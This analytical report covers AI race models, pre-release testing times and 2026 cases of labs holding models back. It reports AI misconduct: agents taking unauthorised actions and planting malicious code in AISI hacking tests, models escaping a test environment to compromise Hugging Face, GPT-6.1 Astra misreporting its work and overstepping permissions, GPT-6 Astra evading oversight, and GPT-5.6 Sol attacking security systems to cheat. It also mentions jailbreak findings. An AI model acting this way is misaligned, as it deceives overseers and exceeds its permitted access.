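In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader creates risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that every lab does. Three labs go through a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to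 win if it reaches the end of the takeoff earlier.

In a race among three labs, one that speeds up a little endangers all three companies but would lose only its own. It therefore counts a third of the industry's expected loss and none of the loss to people outside the industry, while it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. With N labs, each counts 1/N of the industry's expected loss.

In Gan's model, a lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the total danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = ½, the threshold for three labs is about 8.3% a month. A common rule that slowed all three equally would leave their odds unchanged, so together they would accept a delay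 at a threshold of just r, or 0.25% a month, which is 33 times lower.

| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race, each with 5% of its computing power on safety | 75.0% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the others respond freely | 57% |
| Three labs race, each with 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| Common rule that may cost at most 12 months, 5% on safety | 47% |
| Common rule, 5% on safety | 5.8% |
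| Common rule, 25% on safety | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety helps less than one might expect, because the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 75%. Slowing down together helps much more, even without extra safety spending.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18-month length of a full-speed takeoff are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chooses the value of κ that makes this an equilibrium. The common rule cuts that research to 0.06% of computing power and lengthens the takeoff to 69 months. It works so well partly because, in the model, safety knowledge accumulates steadily during the takeoff and the danger ends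 when the takeoff does.

If the starting assumption is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Below about 11.8%, the model cannot be calibrated, because labs do not race that hard at any value of κ. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though those researchers were not assuming such a fast takeoff.

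The 57% risk in the table most directly shows what one company's caution achieves. When only one lab slows down, its rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the benefit of the common rule. Most of that benefit follows from the assumption that each lab accounts for a third of the danger, so slowing one would lower the risk to about 61% even if the others did not react. If only the leader created danger, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, slowing one of three evenly matched labs would not directly reduce the risk. The careful lab also finishes about four years after its rivals and has roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize.

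In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, and the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. A more fragmented industry puts a larger share into speed, and beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal.

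Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. This result assumes that labs keep no research private, and it leaves out foreign rivals. Releasing a finished model's weights is a much weaker form of openness, but the result is a reason not to treat openness in general as a sign of haste.

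### Does safety work always cost speed?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety slows a team by definition, because the model subtracts a team's safety from its capability, but this effect can become unimportant. The parameter µ is the highest capability a team can have. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets µ as how hard the AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose complete safety if µ is at least the number of teams times e, the level of enmity between them. For three teams with e = 1, that means a µ of at least 3.

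In other models, more safety work does not mean slower development. In Gan's model, labs take the extra computing power for safety from the share that serves customers, and then race faster because the race has become less dangerous. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster progress on safety raises the speed at which two firms can advance without risk. Safety research slows a company down only if it uses people, chips or time that would otherwise have gone into capabilities.

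A company can also lose customers by neglecting safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which two teams share the market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety may be found out, in which case it sells nothing. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival. If it isn't caught, it gets 60% of the market instead of half, so skipping precautions lowers its expected share once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six. This calculation leaves out the prize for winning the race, which could justify a larger risk. Bengio and colleagues also warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI.

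Some precautions make a release possible. Several developers added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, and without them a company that took its own test results seriously would have had to delay its release. The assumption that safety slows a company down fits best when the company has to hold back a finished model until slow tests are complete, or not train a more capable one. It fits poorly when a larger safety team can work in parallel with everyone else.

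### How much concern would change a release date?

The first of the three claims, that less safety-oriented companies release sooner, holds only if the difference in concern is large enough to outweigh competition. Gan's hurdle gives an idea of how large. If each lab gives the shared danger w times the weight that a profit-seeking company gives it, the hurdle is divided by w. With w at 33, all three labs would choose the common rule's pace even without the rule. That weight is high for a company that cares somewhat more than its rivals, but very low for one that counted the lives of everyone on earth. The models therefore show that moderate concern has little effect when the prize is valuable, not that concern is powerless in general.

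Contrary to the common account, a large technology firm in this model has more reason to be careful than a lab with little besides its hopes of winning, because a catastrophe would also destroy the firm's other businesses. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the two are worth the same, racing labs cut their capability research to 8.4% and the risk falls to 48.7%.

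A competitor's position in a race may affect its safety choices more than its temperament does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired players repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Among the 338 players analysed, attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict who played unsafely. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafely.

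The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made players significantly less likely to choose the unsafe move in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers turned to this question only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat a shared danger. The experiment does suggest that a company's release lag may reflect its rivals' last move more than its own values.

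A company that releases a model early may care as much about catastrophe as its rivals do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. If several developers honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, the one that most underestimates the danger will go first.

### Who should want a binding rule?

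A company can want a rule that slows every lab without having any special concern for humanity, so its support for a strict law is poor evidence of altruism. By Gan's payoff formula, such a rule would more than triple each lab's expected value if racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, but would raise it by only about 19% if the risk is 25%. This suggests that a company's lobbying could depend more on how large it believes the risk is than on how much it cares about other people.

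Companies in different positions in the race would favor different forms of the rule. A law that froze every company's capabilities at their current level would keep followers behind the leader, while a cap on only the frontier would let them keep catching up, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. A company that is behind may therefore oppose a freeze for commercial reasons but accept a cap. A fair test of the second claim has to allow for each company's position.

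*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) suggests that regulators would not have to work out which companies are careful. It models a regulator facing a single firm that may know more than the regulator does and may be more willing to gamble than society is. The best policy in the worst case is a cap on how far the firm can scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The cap holds back a reckless firm. A firm that stays below the cap does so because it gains more from waiting for information than from pressing on, and on average that choice does not hurt society either. The cap gives the same guarantee for every firm in that range of attitudes to risk. The model has no rivals in it, so it can't show whether a speed limit in one country would hold up against competitors in another.

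### What a lead buys

The third claim is that the leader can pause in a way no other developer can. If only the most advanced system creates danger, the leader can hold the frontier still until a rival catches up. A lead worth six months of full-speed work allows a six-month pause or a year of work at half speed. After that, the rival determines how fast the frontier moves. A careful company with no lead can stop its own work, but another developer's model will still be at the frontier.

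A longer pause requires rivals to stop too, and each must believe that the others will. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop only once, permanently. It quotes Hassabis and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. If firms with this preference can immediately see each other stop, and each knows that the other is rational, competition ends at a definite point. If they learn of a stop too slowly, they may race until disaster, even though both would have preferred to stop.

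Doubt about a rival's character can have the same effect. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. In the case where the danger is already high enough for both to want a joint stop, what happens depends on how much they trust each other:

- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and both are equilibria.
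- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection usually helps, but it can backfire when firms trust each other only moderately, because each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

This is the strongest theoretical support for the third claim. A company with a reputation for carelessness can make a pause impossible even if it would have stopped, because its rivals won't risk stopping first. The same applies to a careful company that its rivals distrust. If they suspect that it would use a pause to extend its lead in secret, its good intentions give them no reason to stop. They would need to see what it is training, and to trust that it can see what they are training.

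## Do less safety-focused companies test less and release sooner?

A company in a hurry can save time most easily during the release lag, the period between finishing a model's training and selling it. During this period, staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, outside specialists try to defeat its safeguards, and engineers fix the problems both groups find. Because the release lag excludes training, whose length depends largely on chips and money, it is the right measure for the claim that less safety-focused companies test less and release sooner. However, companies seldom publish the dates needed to calculate it.

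### Release lags

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how much developers disclose, found that only seven describe the stages of a release, such as internal use, testing by trusted outsiders and general availability. These descriptions don't necessarily include dates.

The publicly known lags before release are measured from different starting points. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and announced its release to a limited set of partners six weeks later, in a system card dated 7 April. GPT-4's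 seven months include all of its post-training, whereas the six weeks for Mythos begin when a version was already good enough to use, so the gap between the two figures isn't good evidence that Anthropic was hastier than OpenAI.

Buck and Anders think that companies wait less than they used to before releasing a model, and now tend to release it fairly soon after they finish training and evaluating it. They attribute this mostly to competition, which fits the models of a technology race.

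The end of the lag can be as hard to date as its start. Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips, so few people could use the download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore suggests recording four dates for each model: its announcement, access through the developer's servers, publication of the weights, and the day a given kind of user can run it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's flagship of September 2026 went first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users over the following days.

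Outsiders know even less about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on what companies should publish about models that only their own staff use. It proposes disclosures on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. If companies also disclosed when internal use began, outsiders could at least tell how long a working model had existed before its release.

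The best available substitute is the time between an outside organisation's first access to a model and the model's release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these dates from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it. The last row below comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

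| Model | Company | First known outside access | Release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
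| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 26 October 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 22 |

If the first claim were correct, Anthropic's intervals should be longer than OpenAI's, because Anthropic has the higher safety score. These dates don't support that, since Anthropic's three models average 10 days and OpenAI's three average 22. Six models are far too few to show that OpenAI is the more patient company, and some testers may have had unpublished earlier access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, so its figures could be too low.

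A fairer comparison uses the same tester in the same month. In February 2025 the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do without human help, had access to an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days. Most of its testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also released that month, took one week.

### How often companies release

The number of releases a year is easier to count, but it doesn't measure how long a company waits between finishing a model and releasing it. A company that releases a model every two months may have finished each one six months earlier, with three finished models waiting at any time. Another company may release only once a year, but within a week of the end of training.

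The largest count is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI. It lists 375 releases, including minor versions, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, an average of almost 12 a year for each company.

In the autumn of 2026, the two highest scorers in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI, upgraded their flagship models at nearly the same pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is dated 1 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the upgrade 69 days later, on 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days later. Meta went from Muse Spark, which the index graded in June, to Muse Spark 1.3 by September.

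Frequent releases aren't necessarily reckless, because a small upgrade adds little danger. SecureBio found mixed changes in biological abilities between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but no step change. However, frequent releases mean testers start on the next model soon after they finish the last. They also limit how long each test can run, unless companies give outside testers earlier access.

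### Who tests the models, and for how long

The Future of Life Institute asked companies to name who had tested their leading models before release and to say how long the testers had. The table combines the answers with information from the companies' system cards, and adds the November models. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Irregular tests their hacking skills.

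| Company | Model | Release | Outside testers | Longest known access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | by June 2026 | AISI | no answer |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | METR, AISI | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | 2 to 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | AISI, SecureBio | 22 days |
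| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | by June 2026 | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark | by June 2026 | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | no answer |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | none specified | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | by June 2026 | none commissioned | – |
| DeepSeek | V4 | by June 2026 | no public mention | – |

Google, Meta and xAI have since released newer models. Microsoft is absent because the institute does not grade it. The newsletter AI Central reports that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. xAI's later models may therefore get more outside scrutiny than Grok 4.1 did.

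The companies differ most clearly in whether they appear to use outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta named outside testers, while the other five companies in the index, including Alibaba and Mistral, did not. The four that named testers also have the highest safety scores, but outside testing is itself part of the Risk Assessment grade. These companies still rank in the top four when Risk Assessment and Information Sharing are excluded and the remaining four domains are averaged, though Meta (0.93) is only just ahead of Alibaba (0.78). If safety scores and outside testing were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of this match.

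This gives some support to a rough version of the claim that less safety-oriented companies test less. Meta's place among the four shows that a large technology company can have a long list of testers despite a poor grade. But the four are American companies with large budgets, so they differ from DeepSeek and Mistral in more than safety orientation.

The order among the four companies is unclear. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported the same maximum length of access. Anthropic and Meta, whose scores are the furthest apart of the four, did not answer the question.

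Anthropic also declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its hacking tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside hacking tests and tightened containment. The pause could have been a precaution, but Anthropic had allowed AISI to test the equally restricted Mythos 5, and Ticong found no explanation for the difference. METR did test Mythos 5.1. AISI's exclusion seems to have been brief, because the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that the next system card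 again has a section on AISI's tests.

The length of access matters most when a tester finds a problem. SecureBio reported one to OpenAI four days after it first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra. With the separate biology filters switched off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and SecureBio delivered its final report four days before release.

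Seven months earlier, AISI had less opportunity to check GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards on hacking requests in general. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* points out that AISI could not verify the final configuration.

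Companies also control how much outside testers can do and publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards include about outside tests. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

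None of the nine companies reported having independent experts check its internal tests of dangerous capabilities. Of the four leading companies, Anthropic and Meta said they had released exactly what they tested, while Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests and did not mention them in the model card.

The slowest tests are trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because someone has to recruit the participants and watch them work. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for 4.7, and OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised one since GPT-5. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic brought in teams of experts. In a task involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Anthropic evidently still runs slow tests for some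 models, so a single system card is weak evidence of how a company usually tests.

### The reports of 2025 and what has changed

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The dates that miclchen collected fit the report. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its release, and gave outside experts about two and a half months with GPT-4o before launch. METR later had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. Some of the drop in testing time may reflect a change in the kind of testing, since the GPT-4 experts did open-ended testing while METR ran a set of prepared tasks.

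At least some testers then got more time. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 and two on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later in 2025. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra for almost three weeks that autumn. In July 2026, however, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share one rate-limited connection to a model, so they cannot make up for lost days by running more tests at once.

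Under a voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most test methods and severe risks. METR's testing of GPT-5 just met that standard if METR kept its access until the day of release, which is uncertain. SecureBio had 15 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered its final report. AISI had three business days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

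The other complaint in 2025 was that safety documentation came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. In the meantime, people could use a leading model without any published account of its dangers.

The law has since removed most of that freedom. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on a frontier model's catastrophic risks before releasing the model to the public. New York will require the same from the start of 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on the day of the model's release. Anthropic's card for its 5.2 models was out within two days of their release, when Mowshowitz published a long review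 of it.

Publishing a system card on time is now weak evidence that a company is safety-focused, because careless companies have to do it too. Companies still differ in what their cards contain. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, for instance, refers readers to an earlier model's report for details of the tests.

### Late releases in Europe

Companies sometimes release a model in the United States and keep it out of Europe for weeks or months. These delays can look like caution at first. It is much easier to find out when they began and ended than when a model finished training.

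GovAI compared launch dates across regions for the 375 releases it studied. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI counted 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

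The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more problems than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended.

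These delays are evidence of legal exposure, because the companies had already released the same models in Texas. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous there, so a company worried about catastrophe would hold it back everywhere.

A comparison of the EU and the UK supports this reading. They have broadly similar data protection laws and got the same models from the same companies, but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes the extra delays to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

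Meta's high rates also make no sense as a measure of caution. They would make Meta the most careful of the four companies, but its safety score is by far the lowest. Data protection law is a more plausible explanation, since Meta runs social networks full of personal data.

Anthropic is a smaller example. Its Claude 3 Opus app reached the EU 71 days late, when the model was the most capable in the world. But European developers could build on the same model from the first day through Anthropic's API, which lets other software use the model. Anthropic would have closed the API too if it had thought the model was too dangerous for Europeans.

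In the first five months of 2026, GovAI recorded no delays of publicly released models in either place, and suggested that the companies had become better at compliance and that regulators had clarified the rules. Companies restricted a few models to selected users in that period, but those restrictions applied in the United States too.

### Other reasons for a long or short lag

A product for the public needs different checks from an API. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on users under 18 and on simulated conversations about mental health. A company that sells mainly to businesses can spend less time on these checks and more on testing what happens when a model works unsupervised inside a customer's systems. A consumer company could therefore have a longer lag before release and still spend fewer days testing for severe risks.

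A long lag before release may not be the safer choice, since a company can keep using an unreleased model to build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the company's private systems then pull further ahead of anything outsiders can study or prepare for. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse of a newly dangerous model in the short term, but it tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a misaligned model could already do harm at that stage.

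Distance from the frontier is the biggest complication in comparing companies. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A developer four months behind can see what customers and criminals have done with other companies' models of similar ability. The first company to reach that level did not have this evidence. This may justify shorter tests at DeepSeek or Z.ai, though publishing the weights is a reason for longer ones.

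Meta can no longer use this argument, because in September 2026 its Muse Spark 1.3 ranked above GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of model abilities, in results quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison. Meta is now close enough to OpenAI in capability for a fair comparison of their testing times, and its safety score is about one grade point lower than OpenAI's. Meta has named the organisations that tested Muse Spark but has not told the Future of Life Institute how long any of them had to test it.

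## Which companies have held models back over safety?

Ordinary release lags are hard to measure, but companies sometimes announce that they are delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because a model could be dangerous. These decisions bear directly on whether less safety-focused companies release sooner, because holding back a finished model usually means losing sales. They are easy to misread, since the company chooses what to announce and outsiders often can't check the reason it gives.

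OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each held back a model before ChatGPT's release, at least partly over safety concerns. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of mass-produced fake news and spam, and released the full version nine months later. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because of concerns about unsafe and false answers. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and has said that it waited to avoid starting a race, which began with the release of ChatGPT.

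Four cases from 2026 involve much more capable systems:

| System | What the company held back | For how long | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | general release | 9 weeks; a version with looser safeguards is still restricted | ability to find software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | release and some internal work | up to 4 weeks after the announcement | hacking ability |
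| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | release | permanently | deception and unauthorised actions |
| Muse agent (Meta) | release | "several months" | safety and security work |

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding software flaws, which criminals can use to break into computers but the software's makers can repair if they find out first. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) put their number at about 150, and South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that the US government was among those with access.

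On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with guardrails against risky uses such as cybersecurity (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*, 2026). It continued to restrict Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards.

For nine weeks, most of Anthropic's customers could not buy its best model. They could still buy its older ones, so Anthropic gave up additional income but kept its existing income. The guardrails probably also made the model less useful for defending computer systems, which takes many of the same skills as attacking them.

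The Mythos case has better outside confirmation than the other three, because about 150 organisations could see for themselves what the model could do. They couldn't tell whether its hacking ability was Anthropic's only reason for holding it back. In *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, Barlow (2026) wrote sceptically that Anthropic had presented Mythos as too dangerous and then launched a public version with a warning attached. Calling the model too dangerous and then releasing it is consistent if the guardrails work. FAR.AI's researchers failed to defeat the safeguards on one of Anthropic's leading models, which gives some reason to think that the company's guardrails do work.

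### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's slowdown began with an accident in July 2026, when its models escaped from a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI had not publicly named and later deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Astra, the next flagship, was not involved.

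In early August an OpenAI engineer, Michael Dalton, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". That same week, tests of Astra gave OpenAI a second reason. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates hacking ability as Critical if a model meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks for them, without human help.
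- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The company said it would expand its testing before any release. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and temporarily halted some training.

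Further tests made Astra look more dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another exercise, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and began releasing the model two days later.

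OpenAI therefore ended the delay because it had new safeguards, not because the danger had turned out to be smaller than it feared. It had tested the safeguards in two main ways. In one, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the other, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking problems and the chance to cheat by attacking security systems within their reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

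OpenAI initially restricted what customers could do with Astra, reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later to more people who defend computer systems. The company also warned that its monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring within the company added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, and the tighter security caused "great cost and delays" to research.

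Astra's delay is harder to measure. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed "parts of" development and release over several weeks, and the release began only 27 days after the company announced the slowdown. Some of that time would have gone into testing anyway. OpenAI had not announced a release date that outsiders could compare with the actual one.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay. This is stronger evidence of the delay than of the reason for it. The two previously unknown flaws are better evidence of the danger, because OpenAI was reporting them to the people who maintain the software, who can check whether they are real. According to OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research also tested Astra's alignment, meaning how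 well its behaviour matches what people intend.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade planned for October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The new model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI found in testing that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

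Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the shelved model "didn't quite meet the bar". That bar may have been based partly on the behaviour of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already warned that Astra could at times evade human oversight, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, but kept selling it.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Customers therefore waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on the planned date. OpenAI lost a few weeks of extra sales and whatever it had spent on finishing GPT-6.1, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

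Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships. So the cancellation doesn't necessarily mean staff stopped using GPT-6.1. However, OpenAI described an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra that could block a model before staff began using it.

OpenAI never sold the model, so customers cannot test it, and the evidence for its faults comes from OpenAI's own tests and the Journal's reporting that researchers had raised concerns. But a company has little reason to invent a finding that its newest model is more deceptive than the one already on sale. SecureBio's outside tests of GPT-6.2 covered biological risks, so they do not show whether that model is more honest than the one OpenAI cancelled.

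### Meta's Muse agent

In September 2026, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed its Muse agent, an assistant that acts on a person's behalf, for several months while engineers worked on safety and security. He was arguing against a coordinated slowdown of the industry, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Both the length of the delay and the reason for it come from Zuckerberg, who was using them to support his argument.

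Meta's delay of several months was longer than Anthropic's nine weeks or either of OpenAI's delays, but that doesn't show Meta was the most careful of the three. Anthropic and OpenAI were mainly holding back abilities that could harm people who had never used their models. Meta also had a commercial reason to delay, because an agent with access to someone's accounts needs good security to be worth using. Zuckerberg called the delay "part of our day-to-day work".

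Zuckerberg said that people won't want agents that are "misaligned with them", and that companies face significant liability if their models cause harm (quoted in Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). If he is right, even a company that cares only about profit will delay an unsafe product, and safety orientation should make little difference to release dates.

This works best for faults that customers notice. A company will lose customers if its agents ignore their owners' instructions, but some customers may want a model that helps them break into other people's computers. Liability should deter companies from selling such a model, but only up to a point, because a catastrophe could cause damage worth far more than everything the company owns.

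Zuckerberg also described outside testing as "industry best practice" and said Meta already uses it in several areas. A tester's dated report on an early version of Muse would be much stronger evidence than his post, especially if it described a serious flaw that Meta later fixed.

### Restraint at other companies

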